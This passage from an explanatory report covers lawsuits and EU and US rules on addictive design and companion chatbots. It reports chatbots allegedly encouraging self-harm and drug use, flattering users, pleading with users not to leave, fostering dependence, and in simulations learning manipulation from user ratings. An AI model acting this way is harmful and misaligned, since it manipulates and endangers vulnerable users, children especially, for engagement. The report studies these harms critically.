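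A second bellwether trial in Los Angeles ended when Meta and Snap settled. The plaintiffs objected to features including endless scrolling and Snapchat's streaks, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap followed on 2 November, two days before opening statements, according to Kitson's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

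Companies may settle because they expect to lose, but also to avoid bad publicity, legal costs or the small risk of a very large award. Settlements also make the verdicts unrepresentative, because companies can settle the cases they fear most and take the rest to trial.

### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people, and that her son had become dependent on one that acted as his romantic partner. In his last exchange with that character, he wrote about coming home to it, and it urged him to do so.

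Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the boy's death. By then, Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

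Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They blamed ChatGPT's memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement, which they said OpenAI had designed to make users dependent.

In October 2025 the Raines added a more specific allegation about engagement, that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to continue them. They said their son's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. Even if OpenAI made this change, its motive is uncertain. Continuing a conversation increases use, but an abrupt refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected.

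OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that the boy had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it does not rule out that the chatbot made things worse. The case was still awaiting trial at the time.

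Many similar suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one filed by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a California court has brought many of the group's earlier cases into a coordinated proceeding.

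Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, and Florida had done so in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. These are allegations, and Meta's settlement does not prove them, although Bernard and Hendrix find many of them similar to the claims against Meta.

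Section 230 probably gives chatbot companies less protection than it gives social networks, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model and not from another user. So they are likely to rely more on arguments about free speech, the user's own choices and doubts about causation.

### Drug deaths and failed safeguards

Dozens of families have sued Snap in Los Angeles over young people who were poisoned, most of them fatally, by counterfeit pills bought from dealers on Snapchat. The families blame disappearing messages, which destroy evidence, and a feature that suggests new contacts, which may introduce teenagers to dealers. Snap replied that Section 230 protected it and that it works to find and remove dealers. In January 2024 Judge Lawrence Riff let most of the claims proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

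The main allegation in these cases is that Snap built a convenient marketplace and policed it badly. Snap may increase use of the app by suggesting contacts, but it gains little engagement from a drug sale. The cases are therefore better evidence of failed safeguards than of emotional manipulation.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student from California, died of an overdose in May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his conversations with ChatGPT to the news site SFGate, which published an account of them in January 2026. Nelson had been asking the chatbot about drugs for about 18 months. It refused at first, but later gave him advice on taking them and at times encouraged him. Shortly before he died, he told his mother about his drug use, and she took him to a clinic. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to handle harmful requests safely and encourage people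 to seek help. Turner-Scott has since sued the company.

The conversations are strong evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards failed. They do not show whether Nelson would have taken the same drugs without it, since he was already interested in them when he first asked. They also do not show why the safeguards failed. The change from refusal to encouragement resembles what Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots learned from user ratings. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and this could happen in a model that was not trained for engagement.

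OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, explains little in either the Raine or the Nelson case. OpenAI released it about two weeks after Adam Raine died and began withdrawing it a month before Nelson died. Earlier versions of the model may also have been too agreeable, but the plaintiffs would need separate evidence of that and of its cause.

Some harmful advice has no obvious connection with engagement. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. A chatbot could make that mistake even if its company earned nothing from longer use. To show that the pursuit of engagement contributed to her death, the parents would need training records or internal tests showing that OpenAI accepted weaker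 safeguards in return for more use or higher ratings. They may be able to obtain such documents through the courts, as the plaintiffs suing Meta did.

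## European Union rules on addictive and manipulative design

Most of the American lawsuits began after someone was harmed. European Union (EU) law relies more on duties that companies must meet in advance, and a regulator can fine a company that neglects them without proving that its product made a particular person ill. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws and enforces many of them against large platforms. A proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

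| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on design |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Law, fully applicable since February 2024 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to users' well-being |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Law, applicable since February 2025 | Bans AI manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Would set age limits and ban addictive features for under-18s |
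| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Would ban manipulative interfaces and let users switch off addictive features |

### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity. The ban excludes practices that older EU consumer and data protection laws already cover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Both the ban and the definition of a dark pattern fit addictive design only loosely.

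The DSA's rules on risk are broader, but they apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Neither article mentions addictive design, but Isola argues that Article 34 covers it, citing a recital (a passage in the law's preamble) about interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties by themselves, so companies can dispute this reading.

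Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users keep the unprofiled feed once they had chosen it, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal. A feed without profiling can still rank posts by popularity, scroll endlessly and play videos automatically, so this rule gives users control over only one of the features that critics call addictive.

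### The AI Act's harm threshold

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
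- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or difficult social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

The significant-harm condition excludes most of the manipulation researchers have measured. People are not significantly harmed by choosing a sponsored novel because a chatbot secretly promoted it, or by leaving a companion chatbot a minute or so late.

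A chatbot that persuaded a recovering addict to take heroin would easily meet the harm condition. The company does not have to intend the harm, but it is unclear how the word "purposefully" applies to a tactic that the model learned from user ratings without anyone planning it.

Emotional dependence is also difficult to address because a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, and the month-long chatbot trials found small average effects or none. The AI Act's preamble does recognise that harm from exploiting a vulnerability can accumulate over time. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, although the AI Act, the DSA and data-protection law may apply to them. A chapter heading in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer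 organisation BEUC, refers to the AI Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependence.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's objections so that the company can answer them, but does not decide the case.

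In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also considered the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

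The Commission says TikTok's design shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". The research on individual features is too limited to support such a confident description. But the Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk diligently or to reduce it effectively, not that infinite scroll causes depression. Kentucky's complaint cites tests in which TikTok's time-limit tool barely reduced teenagers' use, which supports the case that TikTok did not reduce the risk effectively.

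On 10 July the Commission made much the same finding against Meta. It wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default on Instagram and Facebook, and a less "engagement-oriented" recommender, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). This goes further than Meta's settlement with the American states, which allows infinite scroll. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Meta replied that the findings did not properly reflect its steps to protect teenagers. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis "contestable" and describes the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. That criticism is plausible because the DSA has no explicit rule on addictive design, but Article 34 mentions mental well-being, so the Commission's case does not depend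 on the recital alone.

On 24 July, the European Commission issued a separate preliminary finding against TikTok over minors' privacy (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). Minors could make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account might see their videos. The Commission wants minors' accounts to be visible by default only to users they have accepted.

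On 6 November the Commission returned to TikTok's recommender, making a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes". The more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

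In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts that watching similar videos repeatedly can harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how the company dealt with that risk. TikTok uses software to break up runs of similar videos, but does not say how much repetition it tolerates. It rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos about suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges it removed for breaking its rules. Isola points out that those removals cannot show whether the software works, because the software deals with videos that break no rule. A relevant measure would be how often users still get a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

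TikTok and Meta can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. A company can also offer binding commitments, as TikTok did in August 2024 when it agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos on its TikTok Lite app. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision or fine in either design case.

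BEUC (2026) sees the February finding as proof that the DSA can curb addictive design, but also wants rules that address it directly. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, also calls for clear, binding rules. Dittmer cites two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok's feed led children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Enforcing a general duty to reduce risk requires a long investigation of each company, whereas a rule against a named feature would apply to all of them at once.

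### The KIDS Act

The full title of the Commission's proposal for children is "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". According to Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, it followed a 156-page report in which an expert panel recommended EU-wide restrictions on social media for under-13s. In an earlier resolution, the European Parliament (2025) said that one in four young people had problematic smartphone use. Like Meta's counts of compulsive users, that figure depends on where researchers set the threshold.

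Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, sets out the age tiers:

| Age | Access to social media under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account, though parents could use a special tool to show child-friendly videos on their own device |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up, with limited contacts and at most one hour a day |
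| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, subject to the safety rules for minors |

The EU KIDS Act would give platforms six months to disable existing accounts that under-15s had set up for themselves, according to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

The safety rules would protect everyone under 18 and cover games, video platforms and chatbots. Companies could not use reward tricks on minors, send them push notifications during sleeping hours or show them infinite scroll without stopping points. Profiles would be private by default, and minors could reset their recommendations. Very large companies would have to submit a compliance plan for outside audit. The Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide sales.

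Rijo reports that recommenders would also have to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors, which are signals people give without meaning to, such as lingering on a video. Of all the proposed rules, this one intervenes most directly in the ranking score. It would stop a feed from treating a teenager's inability to look away as a preference. It might not affect the insulting post in the first worked example, because that post ranked highest on predicted replies, which are deliberate.

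CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objects that the Commission has postponed decisions on technical and security standards, so Europeans must trust an age-checking system before anyone knows how it will work. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, says that adults would also have to prove their age, which would exclude people without identity documents or a smartphone. The Commission replies that its age-verification app stores no identity documents or biometric data, which addresses part of the privacy concern but not the exclusion. Enforcement may also be difficult, since most Australian 12- to 15-year-olds could still use major platforms after a similar ban.

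The proposed KIDS Act overlaps with existing law. Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do so (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines describe measures that platforms may take, and the KIDS Act would make many such measures mandatory.

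### Emotional dependence on chatbots

The KIDS Act would set a minimum age for social media accounts but takes a different approach to chatbots, which many younger children already use. In a June 2026 survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 40% of those aged 11 or 12 said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the users in that age group, 14% said they confided in it. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) therefore asks whether the proposed rules fit how children use AI.

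Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the law would stop chatbots from acting as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 would apply to companion chatbots and to general ones that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, though the smallest firms would be exempt from monitoring. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not start automatically or appear prominently.

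In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) approves of the attention to design but doubts that providers can tell where attachment ends and dependence begins. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them to come back. Each message looks harmless, but together they may lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

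Regulators could begin with behaviour that is easier to judge, such as a chatbot protesting when a child says goodbye or claiming that nobody else understands the child. These replies simulate a relationship in a way that discourages leaving, and the audit of companion apps shows that testers can measure them. Roeingh also observes that Article 14 does not expressly address the training that can produce agreeable, human-like behaviour. This omission may matter less than it seems, because providers would be responsible for a system's behaviour whatever its cause.

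### The memory problem

Article 14 would also stop chatbots from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The Commission reasons that persistent memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. Remembering past conversations also makes a chatbot seem more like a friend who knows the child. But if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a chatbot without access to that conversation may treat a vague remark this morning as harmless.

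The safety exception is meant to solve this problem, but it depends on the chatbot detecting warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 1,000 conversations with minors reveals suicidal thoughts, and that the software detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the chatbot would keep notes on 90 of the 100 real warnings and miss ten. It would also keep notes on 999 conversations that contained no warning, so only about one note in 12 would concern a child who had revealed suicidal thoughts. An unnecessary note does much less damage than a missed warning, which is a reason to set the detector to flag more conversations, but doing so would make the rule less effective at limiting memory.

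Some warning signs also emerge only gradually. A child might stop mentioning friends one week, sleep badly the next and later give away a favourite possession. A chatbot that deletes each remark as harmless cannot detect the pattern. As a compromise, the company could store earlier conversations separately and let only a safety system read them. The chatbot could then respond to a risk without using what the child has confided to seem closer to the child. But the company would still hold the sensitive record and would need strict rules against using it for anything else.

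The evidence on what a memory limit would achieve is mixed. Memory made little difference to adults' attachment in the four-week British trial, so a better reason for a limit is that simulated chatbots used stored notes to choose whom to manipulate. However, a limit on remembering earlier conversations might not cover a teenager who keeps a single conversation going for weeks, and OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

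### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults as well as children. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country wrote into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the more important reason for the change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

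Article 10 would forbid any trader to deceive or manipulate consumers through the design of its online interface. This would close the gap that the DSA left for practices covered by older laws. The article comes with a blacklist of ten dark patterns, including fake notifications, repeated requests to reconsider a decision and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. Regulators would not have to prove in each case that a listed practice is unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law.

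Continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law has traditionally focused on purchases, but users of a free feed give time and attention instead of money. Under this definition, a design that distorts someone's decision to keep scrolling can be unfair even if they never buy anything.

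Article 17 has a separate rule for addictive features, because autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage excessive or compulsive use. Companies would mainly have to let users switch such features off. Chatbots that simulate a relationship are obvious candidates for the rule on AI, but an off switch suits them poorly because removing the companion behaviour would make them a different product, whereas someone who turns off autoplay can still watch the same videos.

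The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The estimate covers all the measures together, so it does not show how much the off switch would contribute. Any such estimate also depends on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling.

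The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed law leaves it out. Article 12 bans only profiling-based advertising to people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, and advertising based on especially sensitive data, such as health or religion. A lender could therefore infer from someone's late-night searches that they were desperate for money, and target them, without breaching Article 12. The Act's general rules on unfair practices might apply, but a regulator would have to prove unfairness in the particular case.

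Those general rules would also broaden the definition of vulnerability. The current directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity, and the proposal adds any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, emphasises that ordinary exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Courts would probably have to decide whether such states are grave enough to count.

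### The dispute over the off switch

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred the features to be off unless users switch them on. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that, as with cookie banners, confusing controls will annoy people until politicians weaken the rules.

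Default settings could make a large difference. Suppose that going without autoplay and endless scrolling saves a person 20 minutes a day. If the features start on and 5% of users turn them off, the average saving is one minute. If they start off and 40% of users turn them on, the average saving is 12 minutes. The real gap would probably be smaller, because people who choose to turn the features off may have more unwanted use to cut.

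That possibility is also the best argument for the Commission's approach, since an off switch would help people who want it without inconveniencing those who like autoplay. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, said the aim was "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). But someone with a self-control problem may turn the feature back on late at night. A switch that is hard to find and easy to reverse would also lack the guidance and temporary lock-outs that accompanied time limits in the American phone experiment.

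Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company could defend a feature by arguing that it cannot be manipulative if users can switch it off. The proposal would be clearer if it stated that providing a switch does not make an otherwise unfair design lawful.

Businesses worry about cost. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think-tank report published before the proposal, lists competitiveness among the concerns the law must balance with consumer protection. Companies would have 12 months to comply once the Act entered into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls a short time to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. Services that run on advertising might lose more from reduced viewing time than from the redesign, and that loss is hard to avoid if a rule reduces unwanted use. It may be temporary, as it was when Facebook sent fewer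 notifications.

Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. The KIDS Act may move faster, since many governments already support age limits for social media. The DSA took almost two years from proposal to adoption. If the Digital Fairness Act took as long, it would become law in autumn 2028 and apply from autumn 2029. Until then, adults' main protection under EU law against addictive design will depend on how the Commission, and probably the courts, decide the cases against TikTok and Meta.

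## Rules in the United States and other countries

The United States has no national law on addictive design comparable to the EU's. States have passed their own laws, mostly to protect minors, and technology companies have challenged many of them under the First Amendment. Other governments have gone further by barring children from social media or regulating how chatbots treat users' emotions.

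| Approach | Law or plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on minors' feeds | California SB 976 | Courts have let most of it take effect; appeal pending |
| | New York SAFE for Kids Act | Rules apply from 25 January 2027 |
| | California AB 1709 | Due to take effect in January 2027; three companies have sued |
| Duties on companion chatbots | New York's law and California SB 243 | In force |
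| | California SB 1119 | Mostly applies from 1 July 2027 |
| Age bans | Australia, under 16 | In force since 10 December 2025 |
| | United Kingdom, under 16 | Planned |
| | France, under 15 | Passed, then blocked |
| Rules on emotional design | China's measures on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 |

### Limits on feeds for minors

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from a user's past behaviour. Platforms need a parent's verifiable consent to show one to a minor. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that platforms must, by default, switch personalisation off and limit a minor's feed to an hour a day. The law covers only users that platforms know to be under 18 until 2027, when platforms must start assessing which of their users are minors.

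New York's SAFE for Kids Act similarly requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing minors feeds based on their earlier likes and other engagement, or sending them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The state published its detailed rules in July 2026, and companies must comply from 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

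Large platforms in New York will have to use outside services to check ages. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that users may prove their age with an identity document but do not have to. One service estimates age from an email address by checking whether its owner has used it with, for example, a mortgage lender or credit card company. This spares adults from uploading a passport, but it requires a database that links their email addresses to their finances.

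The best evidence on feeds without personalisation comes from an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The experiment supports the claim that personalisation increases use, but the participants were adults, so it does not show that removing personalisation would improve teenagers' mental health.

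### Free-speech rulings

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged SB 976 before it took effect. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, largely sided with California in September 2025. It let the feed restrictions stand and rejected the argument that the term "addictive feed" was too vague, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*. It also upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default. The court applied intermediate scrutiny to that rule, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). Under this test, a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. But the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts because it singled out a particular kind of content.

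The court also held that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf that their feeds were expressive, because that might depend on each company's algorithm. Meta, Google and TikTok therefore sued separately. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law, holding that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement. But a platform that shows someone cat videos has only predicted that this person will watch, not decided that cats are good. Davila later refused a second request to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

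The mirror comparison suits a feed that ranks posts only by how much it predicts people will watch them. In many feeds, though, people choose the weights in the ranking score. Facebook gave long comments 30 times the weight of a like, saying it did so because conversation was better for people than passive viewing. A company could argue that such a choice is editorial judgement. If courts agreed, platforms would have a legal reason to rank posts by something other than engagement, as many of their critics want.

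The case is now on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and two other organisations have filed a brief arguing that SB 976 also violates teenagers' own rights. They argue that recommendations help young people find speech and help their own posts reach others, as Mackey (2026) explains in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*. This argument does not depend on whether an algorithm expresses anything, so the mirror comparison does not answer it. California can reply that teenagers may still search for posts and follow whomever they like, but a teenager who doesn't know what to search for would lose a way to find posts.

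Courts have become more willing to uphold laws of this kind. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit let parts of another California law on design for children take effect, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt criticises that decision for opening with horror stories and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated. His criticism has some force, because the average effects in population studies are small. However, a state does not have to show that most children are harmed to have an important interest in protecting those who are.

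### California's ban on addictive features

California's AB 1709, signed on 10 September 2026, requires platforms either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users off altogether (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law also counts recommendations as an addictive feature, so it goes further than Meta's settlement with the states.

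An earlier version of the bill would have barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had asked for the change to a ban on features, which it considers more likely to survive in court and to protect children than banning them from the platforms. EFF replies that the bill defines addictive features so broadly that it still amounts to such a ban.

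Which group is right may depend on the product. Snapchat could still offer messaging between friends, but TikTok consists largely of recommended videos, and a version without them might not be worth running for teenagers. If companies decide the restricted version earns too little, they can comply by excluding everyone under 16.

Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November to stop the law before it takes effect. Meta argues in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google argues that it would frustrate YouTube's efforts to give younger users a safe experience. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says that the suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected in August. But the companies have a stronger case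 against the new law in one respect, because SB 976 lets parents consent to a personalised feed, whereas AB 1709 requires platforms to remove the features or the users.

### Duties on companion chatbots

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025. The chatbot must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Its operator must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

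California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with several exemptions. Operators must have a suicide protocol and disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

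These reminders will probably do little about emotional dependence. In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. People also respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to machines. The suicide protocols address a more serious risk, but requiring a company to have a protocol does not ensure that the protocol works. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died.

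California's legislature went much further in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine. For users under 18, chatbots will have to switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law makes some allowance for stored conversations that 16- and 17-year-olds choose to continue.

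The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from behaving in certain ways towards a child. Several of these match behaviour that researchers have measured or found in simulations:

| Behaviour to prevent | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting the child needs to return often | Companion apps gave manipulative replies to up to 59% of goodbyes |
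| Excessive praise or flattery | Adults who used a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives |
| Encouraging the use of narcotics | Simulated chatbots trained on ratings encouraged drug use |
| Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | Month-long trials found small effects on emotional health, or none |

An auditor can check most of these more easily than whether a simulated relationship is likely to create emotional dependency, which is the test the EU has proposed. A chatbot that begs a child to stay breaks the rule whether or not the child becomes dependent. "Excessive" praise is harder to judge, though the law gives some guidance, since the test is whether the praise is out of proportion to the context.

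When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The law requires only one of these, although news reports described the parental alert as compulsory. Having a choice matters for children who are in danger at home, and the law does not require an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

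Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

The law deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors. The deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, because nothing in the text delays it, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. For the six months in between, California may have no rule requiring even the three-hour reminders for minors.

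Other states are considering their own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August. California has also temporarily banned toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026).

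Proposals in Congress differ mainly over whether the law or parents should decide how minors use chatbots. The GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. The CHATBOT Act, introduced by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications.

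### Consumer law and advertising in chatbots

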